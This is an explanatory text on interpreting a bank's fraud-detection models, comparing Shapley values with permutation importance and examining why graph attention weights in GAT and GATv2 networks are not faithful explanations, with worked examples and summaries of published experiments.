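Analysts usually rank features over a whole table by their mean absolute Shapley value, the average size of a feature's Shapley values across rows. It measures how far the feature moves predictions from the average prediction. Unlike permutation importance, which measures lost accuracy, it doesn't require the true outcomes.

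Suppose the truth is y = x + noise, but an overfitted model has learned f = x + 0.5z, where z is a column of random numbers and both features are independent standard normal variables. With independent sampling, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and that distance averages 0.80 for a standard normal variable.

| Feature | Mean absolute Shapley value | Permutation importance on held-out rows |
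|---|---|---|
| x (real effect) | 0.80 | 2 |
| z (overfitted noise) | 0.40 | 0 |

The feature z accounts for a third of the total importance as measured by mean absolute Shapley value. This describes the model correctly, since z does change its predictions. But those changes only add error, so shuffling z does not reduce accuracy. An investigator who must explain a flagged account needs to know about z, while a manager deciding which data to pay for should use the loss of accuracy. A large Shapley score with a permutation importance near zero on held-out rows can therefore be a sign of overfitting, although correlated features can also make the two scores differ.

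SHAP can also divide a model's loss, rather than its prediction, among the features, but only with independent sampling. If the bank in the example did this for squared error, z's contribution would average zero over many held-out rows.

The two measures also scale differently. In the earlier model y = 3x₁ + x₂, the permutation score of x₁ was nine times that of x₂, but its mean absolute Shapley value is only three times as large. Duplicating a feature also reduces its Shapley value less. When a model replaces 3A with 1.5A + 1.5A′, each copy keeps half of A's mean absolute Shapley value under independent sampling, but only a quarter of A's permutation importance.

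### What a Shapley value can't tell an investigator

Investigators may take a positive Shapley value for the number of senders to mean that fewer senders would have lowered the fraud score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can fail to improve on guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, whose Shapley value must equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the number of senders falls into four equally common bands, and two models give these fraud scores:

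| Model | Band 1 (fewest senders) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both models' scores average 0.4, so an account in band 2 has a Shapley value of 0.2 in each. Moving the account to band 1 would lower its score in model A and raise it in model B.

The theorem covers every method whose values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction and which, in a model without interactions, treats each feature separately. It assumes that the background data extend beyond the neighbourhood of the row and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple behaviour elsewhere. In the worst case, any test based only on a feature's attribution then has a true positive rate no higher than its false positive rate. This applies both to predicting which way the output will move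 when the feature changes and to detecting whether it will move at all.

A worst case over all possible models could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. Shapley values performed close to random guessing in nearly every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular data.

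The theorem does not imply that TreeSHAP miscalculates Shapley values or that they fail for every model. In a linear model, for example, dividing a feature's Shapley value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the coefficient. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment used logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, so setting a feature to its average changed the log-odds by exactly the feature's Shapley value under independent sampling. The success of that ranking is therefore weak evidence about more complicated models.

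The theorem also doesn't cover tree ensembles, because it applies only to models that can form continuous sloping lines, and trees produce steps. The experiments didn't include trees either. However, a tree could produce both rows of the table above, so the same inference can fail for a fraud model built from trees.

The theorem doesn't rule out changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that enough such queries give a reliable answer if the output can't change too steeply. A tree ensemble's output can jump, but only at thresholds listed in its trees. An investigator can therefore try one value from each interval between or beyond the thresholds for the number of senders and see every score the account could get by changing that column alone.

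*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. In the earlier example of duplicated sender columns, a faithful ranking must put x₁ first for the model that uses only x₁ and x₂ first for the model that uses only x₂, so it can't be stable. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either tie the two columns, which makes it incomplete, or be wrong about at least one model.

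## Attention weights in graph networks: how they are computed and what they omit

The bank's second chart ranks transfers by attention weight. Like MDI, these weights take almost no extra computation, because the network already calculates them to make a prediction. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced the design in *Graph Attention Networks* and suggested that analysing the weights might make the model easier to interpret, but left that analysis for later. *Quantum Graph Attention Networks* (2025) still describes the weights as interpretable importance scores. An attention weight has an exact meaning, but it is much narrower than importance.

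### One layer, step by step

Call the account that a GAT layer is updating the attending node, i. The layer works as follows:

1. Multiply every account's representation h by a learned matrix W. The result, Wh, is the message that the account passes to its neighbours.
2. Score each neighbour j. Join the transformed representations of i and j end to end, multiply by a learned vector a, and apply LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2.
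3. Exponentiate the scores and divide each by their total over the neighbourhood. This step, called softmax, produces the attention weights.
4. Multiply each message by its weight, add them up, and apply a non-linear function σ.

In symbols, with ‖ for joining end to end:

e(i, j) = LeakyReLU( a · [Wh(i) ‖ Wh(j)] )

α(i, j) = exp(e(i, j)) / sum of exp(e(i, k)) over all neighbours k

h′(i) = σ( sum of α(i, j) · Wh(j) over all neighbours j )

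Suppose account A's three neighbours have scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Most networks run several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own W and a. For citation data, Veličković and his co-authors used two layers. The first had eight heads, whose outputs they joined end to end, and the second usually had a single head that produced the class scores.

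### One ranking for every attending node

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found a limit in the scoring formula. Split the vector a into two halves, a₁ for the attending node and a₂ for the neighbour. The score then becomes

e(i, j) = LeakyReLU( r(i) + s(j) ), where r(i) = a₁ · Wh(i) and s(j) = a₂ · Wh(j)

For a given attending node, r(i) is the same for every neighbour. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest s(j) always gets the largest weight, the one with the second-largest s(j) comes next, and so on. The attending node has no effect on this order and can only make the weights more or less even. For example, if three neighbours have s values of 2, 1 and 0, two attending nodes might weight them like this:

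| Attending node | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| r = −3 | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 |

Brody and his co-authors call this static attention. In the bank's graph, many accounts deal with both a crypto exchange and a supermarket. If a head gives the exchange more weight than the supermarket for one of these accounts, it does so for all of them. An investigator who sees the exchange at the top of a flagged account's chart may mistake this shared ranking for a finding about that account.

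The result applies to each head separately. If two heads rank the exchange and the supermarket in opposite orders, their average can put either one first, depending on which head has the more uneven weights for that account. *A Bird's-Eye Tutorial of Graph Attention Architectures* (Dhole and Yang, 2022) describes a variant that includes edge features in the score. This adds a third term that depends on the pair, such as the size of the transfers between the two accounts, so the ranking can also differ between accounts.

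Brody and colleagues' own solution, GATv2, changes the order of the operations:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GAT | LeakyReLU( a · [Wh(i) ‖ Wh(j)] ) |
| GATv2 | a · LeakyReLU( W[h(i) ‖ h(j)] ) |

In GAT, W and a are consecutive linear steps, so they collapse into one, and the score depends on a simple sum. In GATv2, the LeakyReLU comes between them and acts on several mixtures of the two representations before a combines them. Suppose each representation is a single number, W produces the two differences h(i) − h(j) and h(j) − h(i), and a is (−1, −1). The score is then −0.8 times the distance between the two numbers, so each account gives the most weight to the neighbour most like itself. With neighbours at 1 and 5, an attending account at 1 gives them weights of 0.96 and 0.04, and an attending account at 5 gives them 0.04 and 0.96. No single GAT head can reverse the order like this. Brody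 and colleagues prove that GATv2 can give the highest weight to any chosen neighbour for each attending node, which they call dynamic attention.

An artificial lookup task shows the difference between GAT and GATv2. Each graph has two rows of nodes, with every top node connected to every bottom node. Each bottom node has a letter and a number. Each top node has only a letter, and the model must predict the number that goes with it. A GAT with one head couldn't fit even the training data. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 got every answer right with a single head, even with 100 letters.

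The gap was smaller on real data. GATv2 was more accurate overall on the 12 benchmarks, but on one large citation network, with eight heads, accuracy rose only from 71.5% to 71.9%. On some link-prediction tasks, a network without attention beat both. Brody and colleagues suggest that GAT is enough when some nodes are influential for every node, and that GATv2 is better when different nodes need different rankings of their neighbours. A fraud model could need either, because a known money mule is suspicious whoever deals with it, while monthly payments from a factory are normal for its employees but odd for a pensioner.

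### Why a weight is not a contribution

A weight determines how much of a neighbour's message enters the sum, but the effect on the prediction also depends on the message itself. This is easiest to see in a final layer with one head that outputs the class scores. There, each message contains a number for the fraud class, which is the amount it adds to the fraud score per unit of weight. Suppose these numbers are 0.1, −0.5 and 4 for account A's three neighbours:

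| Neighbour | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| Third | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 |

The contributions add up to 0.37. Ranking the neighbours by the size of their contributions reverses their order by weight. The second neighbour lowers the fraud score, which its weight can't show because weights are never negative. An investigator using the bank's chart would start with the first neighbour, although nearly all of the suspicion comes from the third.

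Even a neighbour's contribution differs from the effect of deleting its transfer. The weights must add up to one, so without the first neighbour, the other two would have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the fraud score would rise from 0.37 to 1. The first neighbour's contribution is positive, but its presence lowers the score because its weak message takes weight that would otherwise go mostly to stronger messages.

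Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the difference between weights and contributions matters in practice. They studied BERT, a language model whose attention layers also add up weighted messages, and measured the length of each message vector before and after weighting. The markers that separate two passages of text had very large weights but short vectors, so they added little to the output. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these markers, against −0.06 for ordinary words. Kevin Clark and colleagues had earlier found that changing the weights on these markers did not affect BERT's predictions of missing words.

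BERT probably puts weight on a marker whose message is close to zero because its attention weights must sum to one, even when no other word provides useful information. A graph network could do the same with a payment processor that nearly every account uses, although BERT's behaviour is only indirect evidence for this. Multiplying each weight by the length of its message would reveal such cases, but not whether a message raises or lowers the fraud score. A long message can also have little effect on the score if later layers don't use it.

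### The number of neighbours

A weight of 0.25 is an equal share for an account with four neighbours, but ten times an equal share for an account with forty. An account with only one neighbour gives it a weight of 1, whatever the network has learned. If the bank ranked all its transfers by raw weight, those involving accounts with only one or two counterparties would tend to come first.

A picture of the weights can mislead in the same way. In the forum thread *How to retrieve attention weights from GAT?*, a user of DGL, a library for graph networks, suspected an error because the weights were uniform. The responder confirmed that they were uniform and explained that the variation in DGL's picture of the weights came mainly from differences in the number of neighbours.

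Li, Shi and colleagues (2019) measured attention weights more carefully in *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*. In GATs trained on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers linked by citations, the largest weight in a neighbourhood averaged 0.279, and the gap between the largest and smallest averaged less than 0.01. In a network of interacting proteins, the largest weight averaged 0.47 in the first layer and 0.91 in the third. The difference probably comes from homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be alike. Papers mostly cite papers on the same subject, so a plain average of the neighbours works well and the GAT gains little from uneven weights.

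Uneven weights don't necessarily matter much for accuracy either. On the protein data, Veličković and his co-authors trained a version of their network that gave every neighbour the same weight. It scored 0.934 on F1, which balances missed labels against false ones, compared with 0.973 for the full GAT. Learned weights clearly helped, but the rest of the network accounted for most of the performance.

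A simple correction is to multiply each weight by the number of nodes that share the total, so that 1 always means an equal share. Zhang, Li and colleagues use entropy to describe a whole neighbourhood in *Understand Graph Attention Network*. Entropy is zero when one neighbour has all the weight, and its maximum is the logarithm of the number of neighbours, reached when all the weights are equal. For weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, against a maximum of 1.10. Both corrections make weights from different accounts comparable, but neither measures how much a neighbour contributes.

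### The share an account keeps for itself

The original GAT counts each node as one of its own neighbours, which is called a self-loop. PyTorch Geometric, another library for graph networks, also adds self-loops by default, according to its documentation page *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GATv2Conv*. If account A's score for itself is 2.30, the exponential of that score is about 10, which equals the sum of its three neighbours' exponentials. A's weight for itself is then 0.5, and the neighbours' weights fall from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05.

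The bank's chart may omit the half of the weight that went to the account's own data. PyTorch Geometric's tool for turning attention weights into explanations keeps only the weights for edges in the original graph, so it drops the self-loops that the layer added (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*). If an analyst then rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, nobody can tell that this half is missing. The layer also has an optional skip-connection, which passes the account's own representation forward without any attention weight.

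### Combining heads and layers

A network with eight heads in one layer and one in the next produces nine weights for every edge, and a chart has room for one. *GNNExplainer* (2019), which used attention as a baseline for its own method, averaged the weights across layers and noted that the right choice wasn't obvious. PyTorch Geometric's tool instead takes the maximum over heads and then over layers, unless the analyst changes the setting. The two rules can disagree:

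| Transfer | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.40 |

Y ranks first by the average and X by the maximum. On Cora, the choice between average and maximum hardly matters because the weights in every head are close to uniform. On the protein data, Li, Shi and their co-authors found that, on average, 65% of the weight in a last-layer head would have to be redistributed to match the average of all the heads. Both rules also treat the heads as equally influential, although each head has its own matrix W and later layers may make little use of some heads. Dhole and Yang describe a design that adds a gate between 0 and 1 to each head, because some heads may be redundant or misleading. In that design, a large attention weight has almost no effect if its head's gate is near zero.

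Layers cause a further problem, because after the first one a neighbour's representation no longer describes that neighbour alone. Suppose account A gives account B a weight of 0.7 in the second layer. In the first layer, B gave 0.1 to itself, 0.6 to account C and 0.3 to A. Multiplying the weights along each path gives

| Original source of the information | Share of A's second-layer weight |
|---|---|
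| B's own data | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| C's data | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| A's own data, returned through B | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |

A chart of second-layer weights would rank B first, at 0.7, but most of that weight leads back to C, an account that A may never have dealt with. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, build edge scores from products of this kind. The products still leave out the messages, so, like single-layer weights, they can differ from the actual contributions.

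### No scores for node features

An attention weight is a single number for a whole message, and the message combines all of the neighbour's columns. *GNNExplainer* notes that attention therefore can't explain a prediction in terms of node features, and *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) left attention out of its comparison of feature rankings for the same reason. PyTorch Geometric's tool rejects requests for feature scores. The bank's second chart has no place for account age, so the absence of age from the chart is not evidence that the graph network ignores it.

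Age could even determine every weight in the chart. Suppose each message contains the neighbour's age and its pass-through share. The vector a uses only the age, and the final fraud score uses only the pass-through share. New counterparties then get large weights, and their pass-through shares decide whether the fraud score goes up or down. Changing either column would change the prediction, but the weights would be the same if the final score used a third column instead.

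Edge features are just as hard to separate. In PyTorch Geometric's GATv2 layer, the amount of a transfer can enter the score but not the message, so it affects the prediction only by shifting weight between neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes other designs that add the edge's features to the message or use them to choose the matrix that transforms it. In those networks, the amount can change a neighbour's contribution without changing its attention weight.

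Attention weights can apply to features if each node represents a column of a table, as in some networks for tabular data. In the bank's graph the nodes are accounts, so the analysts need a method that changes or scores the node features directly to find out how much the network relies on account age.

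## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

An attention weight doesn't account for the neighbour's message or what later layers do with it, so ranking the bank's transfers by attention can put them in the wrong order. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in trained networks. Researchers ran the first ones on text models, where highlighting the words with the most attention had become a common way to explain a prediction.

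### Substituting the weights in text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that give each word of a text a weight and predict from the weighted sum of the words' representations. Most of these networks first read the text in both directions with a recurrent encoder, so each word's representation can depend on all the others. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler network that processes each word separately.

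"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other scores for each word. The gradient measures how steeply the prediction responds to the word while the attention weights stay fixed, and the deletion score is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, attention and gradients had a mean tau of about 0.4 in a recurrent network and 0.69 in a simpler one. Without ties, this means they ordered about 70% and 85% of pairs the same way. Agreement with deletion was a little lower in the recurrent network, at about 0.34. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, tau with gradients was only about 0.1.

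Jain and Wallace hypothesize that the difference between the two encoders comes from what the attention weights apply to. A large weight on "waste" applies to that word alone in the simple network, but in the recurrent network it applies to a representation that already includes information from the surrounding words. The chart still highlights only "waste".

They then changed the weights while keeping the representations fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original attention was highest on "waste" and the substitute was highest on "was", yet both gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Hospital records of patients with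 diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from a few words in them changed the prediction a lot, probably because those words determine the diagnosis.

Gradients and deletion scores can also be wrong, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and the many irrelevant words in a long text add noise to tau. But that noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and deletion scores. The average tau between those two was more than 0.2 higher than the average tau between attention and either of them.

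### A reply and four further tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments that replaced attention weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights separately for each text doesn't show that any trained network would produce the replacement weights. The search for these weights also has a lot of freedom, because an average film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, whose weights all feed into a single number.

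Finding different attention weights that give the same prediction may prove little, as the bank's account A shows. Its three neighbours had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and added 0.1, −0.5 and 4 to the fraud score per unit of weight, for a total of 0.37. Weights of 0, 0.807 and 0.193 also give 0.37. The first neighbour's weight can fall from the largest to zero only because many sets of weights give the same weighted average of three numbers. If A had two neighbours with different messages, only one pair of weights would give that score. An adversarial search will therefore succeed more easily on accounts with many neighbours, whatever the network has learned.

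Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

1. Retrain the network with equal weights on all words and see whether it predicts worse.
2. Retrain it from several random starting points and see how much the weights vary.
3. Give its weights, fixed in advance, to a simpler network that sees one word at a time, and see whether they help.
4. Train a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible.

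Training with equal attention weights lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can't be an explanation where the model doesn't need it. But their test resembles refitting importance because it compares two trained models. A network can rely on its attention layer even if another network would have performed about as well without one.

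Retraining from eight random starting points barely changed the attention weights on SST. On the diabetes records, retraining changed the weights for patients without the diagnosis so much that finding very different substitute weights for those patients is less impressive.

The third test gave these F1 scores for the simple network:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | IMDb film reviews | SST |
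|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Taken from the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The recurrent network's attention weights were better than those the simple network learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter in the data. This doesn't establish that the recurrent network relied on those words, since its representations may have carried the words' meaning to other positions in the text.

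Training did produce adversarial networks. On IMDb, one matched the original's accuracy and differed from its predicted probabilities by only 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. These differences in attention were smaller than those found by searching text by text, and the adversaries' weights mostly worked poorly when used in the simple network. On a fourth dataset, about types of anemia, they worked as well as the original weights.

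Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude by distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. They see no reason to discard attention as a plausible explanation of a prediction, but they think the adversarial networks should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. That includes the bank's investigators if they use the chart to find out why the model flagged an account.

### From words to neighbours

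A graph network mixes data from connected accounts much as a recurrent encoder mixes words, so a second-layer weight on account B also covers data from B's own counterparties. Every GAT with more than one layer therefore resembles the recurrent network more than the simple network.

The test with equal weights is also easy to apply to graph networks. Attention passed it on the protein data, where equal weights gave a lower F1 score. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect less benefit from attention on other data. It analyses simulated graphs in which each class of nodes has a different feature mean. If the means are close together compared with the spread of the features, no attention mechanism can reliably tell edges within a class from edges between classes, and the original GAT gives most neighbours nearly equal weights. If the means are far enough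 apart, attention can separate the edges, but the features alone are then enough to classify every node correctly. Real fraud data may fall between these two cases, or may have patterns that the simulations leave out.

Rank correlations transfer less well because an account with three neighbours has only three pairs to compare, so Kendall's tau can only be −1, −⅓, ⅓ or 1. Pooling the edges of many accounts gives a finer measure, but the result then also reflects how the number of neighbours affects each weight.

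### Following the weights along each path

Shin and colleagues designed their edge score, GATT, for networks with several layers. It multiplies attention weights along the paths that lead to the account being explained:

1. Choose the account whose prediction needs explaining.
2. Find every path through the layers by which a message that crosses a given edge can reach that account.
3. Multiply the attention weights along each path, starting with the edge itself.
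4. Add up the products.

Their worked example gives an edge a score of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. In the bank's terms, suppose A gives B a weight of 0.25 in the second layer of a two-layer network, which is the short path. B's data also reach the final prediction through A's earlier representation, because A gave B a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and gives its own representation a weight of 0.25 in the second. This longer path adds 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

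The usual alternative is to average an edge's weights over the layers, which gives (0.9 + 0.25)/2 = 0.575 for the same transfer. Now add a transfer between B and a third account, C, to which B gives a weight of 0.8 in both layers:

| Transfer | First-layer weight | Second-layer weight | Average | GATT score for A's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.475 |
| C to B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |

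The average ranks C's transfer first, although half of its score comes from a weight that can't affect the prediction for A. In the second layer, A uses B's representation from the first layer, so B's second-layer weight on C matters only for predictions about B. The average also gives each edge the same score whichever account the investigator is examining.

GATT is biased too, because it never ranks a transfer two steps from the flagged account above the transfer that connects it to that account. C's data can reach A only through B, so the product for C's transfer can't exceed A's second-layer weight on B. Even if C is a known mule and B merely passed on C's money, B's transfer still comes first.

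### Results on Cora

Shin and colleagues perturbed an edge's attention scores and recorded how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. On the citation network Cora, this fall had the following correlations with the two edge scores:

| Two-layer network | GATT | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| GATv2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The result for the original GAT is strong evidence against averaging, but the result for GATv2 shows that path products don't always work either. GATT still did well at identifying the edges whose perturbation changed GATv2's predicted label. The two GATv2 results are compatible because a label changes only when an edge has a large enough effect, so a score can find those edges by ranking them near the top. The correlation with confidence also depends on how well the score predicts the sizes of the smaller effects, and a few extreme values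 can change it considerably.

The 0.85 may owe more to the structure of the graph than to learned attention. Li, Shi and their co-authors had found almost equal weights in GATs trained on Cora. If the weights in Shin and colleagues' network were similar, GATT would mostly measure how close an edge is to the target and how many other edges share its neighbourhood. For example, suppose the target account A has three neighbours, and one of them, B, has four, including A and C. Each account also attends to itself, and all the weights in a neighbourhood are equal. The transfer from B to A then has a GATT score of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.31, and the transfer from C to B has a score of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, whereas their averaged weights are 0.25 and 0.20. GATT scores the near transfer about six times as high as the distant one, even though the weights within each neighbourhood are equal.

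Computing GATT with equal weights, as a control, would show how much the learned weights contribute. If this version also had a correlation of about 0.85, the learned weights would add little on Cora. The bank could then get much the same ranking from the graph alone, although GATT would not be wrong, since distance and the number of neighbours do affect a prediction.

### A test that changes the weights it evaluates

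Perturbing attention scores to evaluate attention scores sounds circular, and in part it is. Consider a final layer with one head. Let α be a neighbour's weight, m its message's effect on the fraud score per unit of weight, and r the weighted average of the same quantity over the other neighbours. If we set α to zero and rescale the other weights to add up to one, then

change in fraud score = α · (r − m)

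Without rescaling, the change is −α · m. The weight is a factor in both expressions, so a neighbour with almost no weight can't have much effect unless its message is extreme. For account A, rescaling gives:

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Contribution to the fraud score | Change when its weight is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.07 | +0.63 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.10 | +0.22 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

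The first neighbour has the smallest contribution but the largest effect when removed, because its weight passes to the others. A test based on the size of these changes would support the attention chart's choice to rank it first, while a test based on contributions would contradict it. Both tests describe the same network, but an investigator looking for the source of suspicion needs to find the third neighbour.

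The test is only partly circular. Circularity can't easily explain why one of GATT and the averaged weights did so much better than the other on the GAT, since both come from the same attention scores. The GATv2 results also show that a score built from attention can fail the test. In a standard GAT, setting an edge's weight to zero in every layer and rescaling the rest is the same calculation as deleting the edge, so this perturbation measures a real dependence on that edge.

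The test can't detect influence that doesn't pass through the perturbed weights. If the fraud score depends mainly on account A's own row of the table, every transfer might have a tiny effect, and attention could still rank those effects perfectly. A correlation of 0.85 therefore doesn't show whether the transfers together matter more than account age.

### Planting the answer in the data

Some benchmarks avoid perturbation by building the correct explanation into the data. Shin and colleagues used two such benchmarks, BA-Shapes and Infection. In BA-Shapes, small house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a random graph, and the model predicts each node's role. The correct explanation is the house's edges. In Infection, some nodes are infected, and the model predicts each uninfected node's distance from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation is the path from that infected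 node to the node whose distance is predicted.

GATT recovered the planted edges better than averaged attention weights did on both benchmarks. On Infection, training cannot make the averaged weights fully accurate, because an edge has the same averaged weight for every node, even though it may be on the path to one and irrelevant to another.

BA-Shapes poses a different problem because its nodes have no informative features. A standard GAT can't learn from connections alone, since a weighted average of identical messages is the same message whatever the weights are. Anyone who tests a GAT on this benchmark therefore has to add a node feature, such as each node's number of neighbours, and the result depends partly on that choice.

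In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues ran a broader comparison that included molecules. In one task, a network had to decide whether a molecule contained a benzene ring, and in another, whether it contained both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The atoms in those groups were the known correct explanation. The researchers drew 1,200 molecules for each combination of present and absent groups, so that the presence of one group did not predict the presence of another. They trained many versions of each network and kept the most accurate tenth, all of which scored above 95%.

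In one comparison of explanation methods, attention performed poorly. The best method overall was class activation mapping (CAM), which multiplies each node's last-layer representation by the weights that turn it into a prediction. CAM thus accounts for what a node contributes, which an attention weight alone does not.

This is limited evidence about attention in general, for two reasons. First, most of the other explanation methods also did worse on GATs than on other graph networks, so part of the problem may lie in the GATs. Second, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried only one way of turning attention into scores. They used a single head, averaged each edge's weight over the layers, and gave half of that average to the atom at each end.

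That conversion can go badly wrong even when the network attends to nothing in particular. Each atom's weights for its neighbours add up to one, so if there are no self-loops, every atom gets ½ from its own attention plus half of the weight it receives from others. Consider a carbon atom bonded to three fluorine atoms and to one other atom, which itself has three neighbours. Each fluorine has only the carbon as a neighbour and must give it a weight of 1. With equal weights everywhere, the scores are:

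| Atom | Weight received from neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 1 + 1 + 1 + ⅓ = 3.33 | ½ + ½ × 3.33 = 2.17 |
| Each fluorine | ¼ = 0.25 | ½ + ½ × 0.25 = 0.63 |

A network trained to find fluorine would appear to rely on carbon. The bank would have the same problem if it turned its transfer weights into account scores this way, because a shop with hundreds of one-time customers would get the highest score.

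### When the network solves the task another way

Lukas Faber and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). A benchmark's creator knows which pattern determined the labels, but the trained network may use a different one. An accurate explanation of the network would then score lower than one that merely highlighted the expected pattern.

BA-Shapes allows this. The house has one node at the top, two in the middle and two at the bottom. A network could identify the top node by its two neighbours, each of which has three neighbours. It would not need the edge between the two bottom nodes, yet the benchmark counts that edge as part of the correct explanation. Infection, which Faber and colleagues introduced, is meant to allow fewer alternatives, since a network can't determine a node's distance from an infected node unless information about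 the infection reaches that node along a path.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues showed that a network can easily learn the wrong rule. They labelled molecules according to whether they contained a group P, but made a second group, Q, appear alongside P increasingly often in the training data. As the overlap grew, the networks got worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising molecules with both. Anyone judging explanations of these networks by the labelling rule would have counted highlighting Q as a mistake, even though the networks had learned to rely on it.

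Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues turned this into a test of faithfulness by checking whether an explanation method increasingly highlighted both groups as the network came to depend on both. In another version, they shuffled a growing share of the training labels and checked whether the explanations got worse along with the predictions. In the label-shuffling test, CAM followed the network most closely on every task, for GATs and for two of the other three designs. These tests still use planted patterns, but an explanation scores well by following what the network has learned, including its errors.

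High accuracy partly answers Faber and colleagues' objection. With balanced molecules and accuracy above 95%, a network can't rely much on Q as a stand-in for P. But it could still recognise a benzene ring from four of its six atoms, and a score that highlighted only those four would be marked down even though it correctly identified the atoms the network used.

The bank's real accounts have no planted explanation to check the chart against. The bank could add a few artificial fraud rings to a copy of its data and see whether the chart highlights them, but a good result would apply only to rings of that kind. A bad result would be more useful, if the analysts had first confirmed that the network detected the rings.

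### Small changes to the graph

Fraudsters can change the bank's graph by opening accounts and sending small transfers. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, tested how attention responds to this sort of interference. They picked a small number of nodes at random and attached new edges and new neighbours to them. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products, the results were:

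| Network | F1 before | F1 after | Change in attention (× 10⁻⁷ per edge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.82 | 0.24 | 6.7 |
| GATv2 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 8.8 |
| Graph transformer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.2 |

A graph transformer is a network in which nodes can attend to each other even if no edge connects them. Of the models compared here, it had the most robust predictions and the smallest change in attention.

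The figures for attention are hard to interpret for the other two networks. If a GAT's accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.24, its predictions have changed greatly, and a faithful explanation should change too. Stable attention also isn't valuable by itself. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values, the GAT's attention changed only about a fifth as much, but its F1 score was 0.44 even before the interference.

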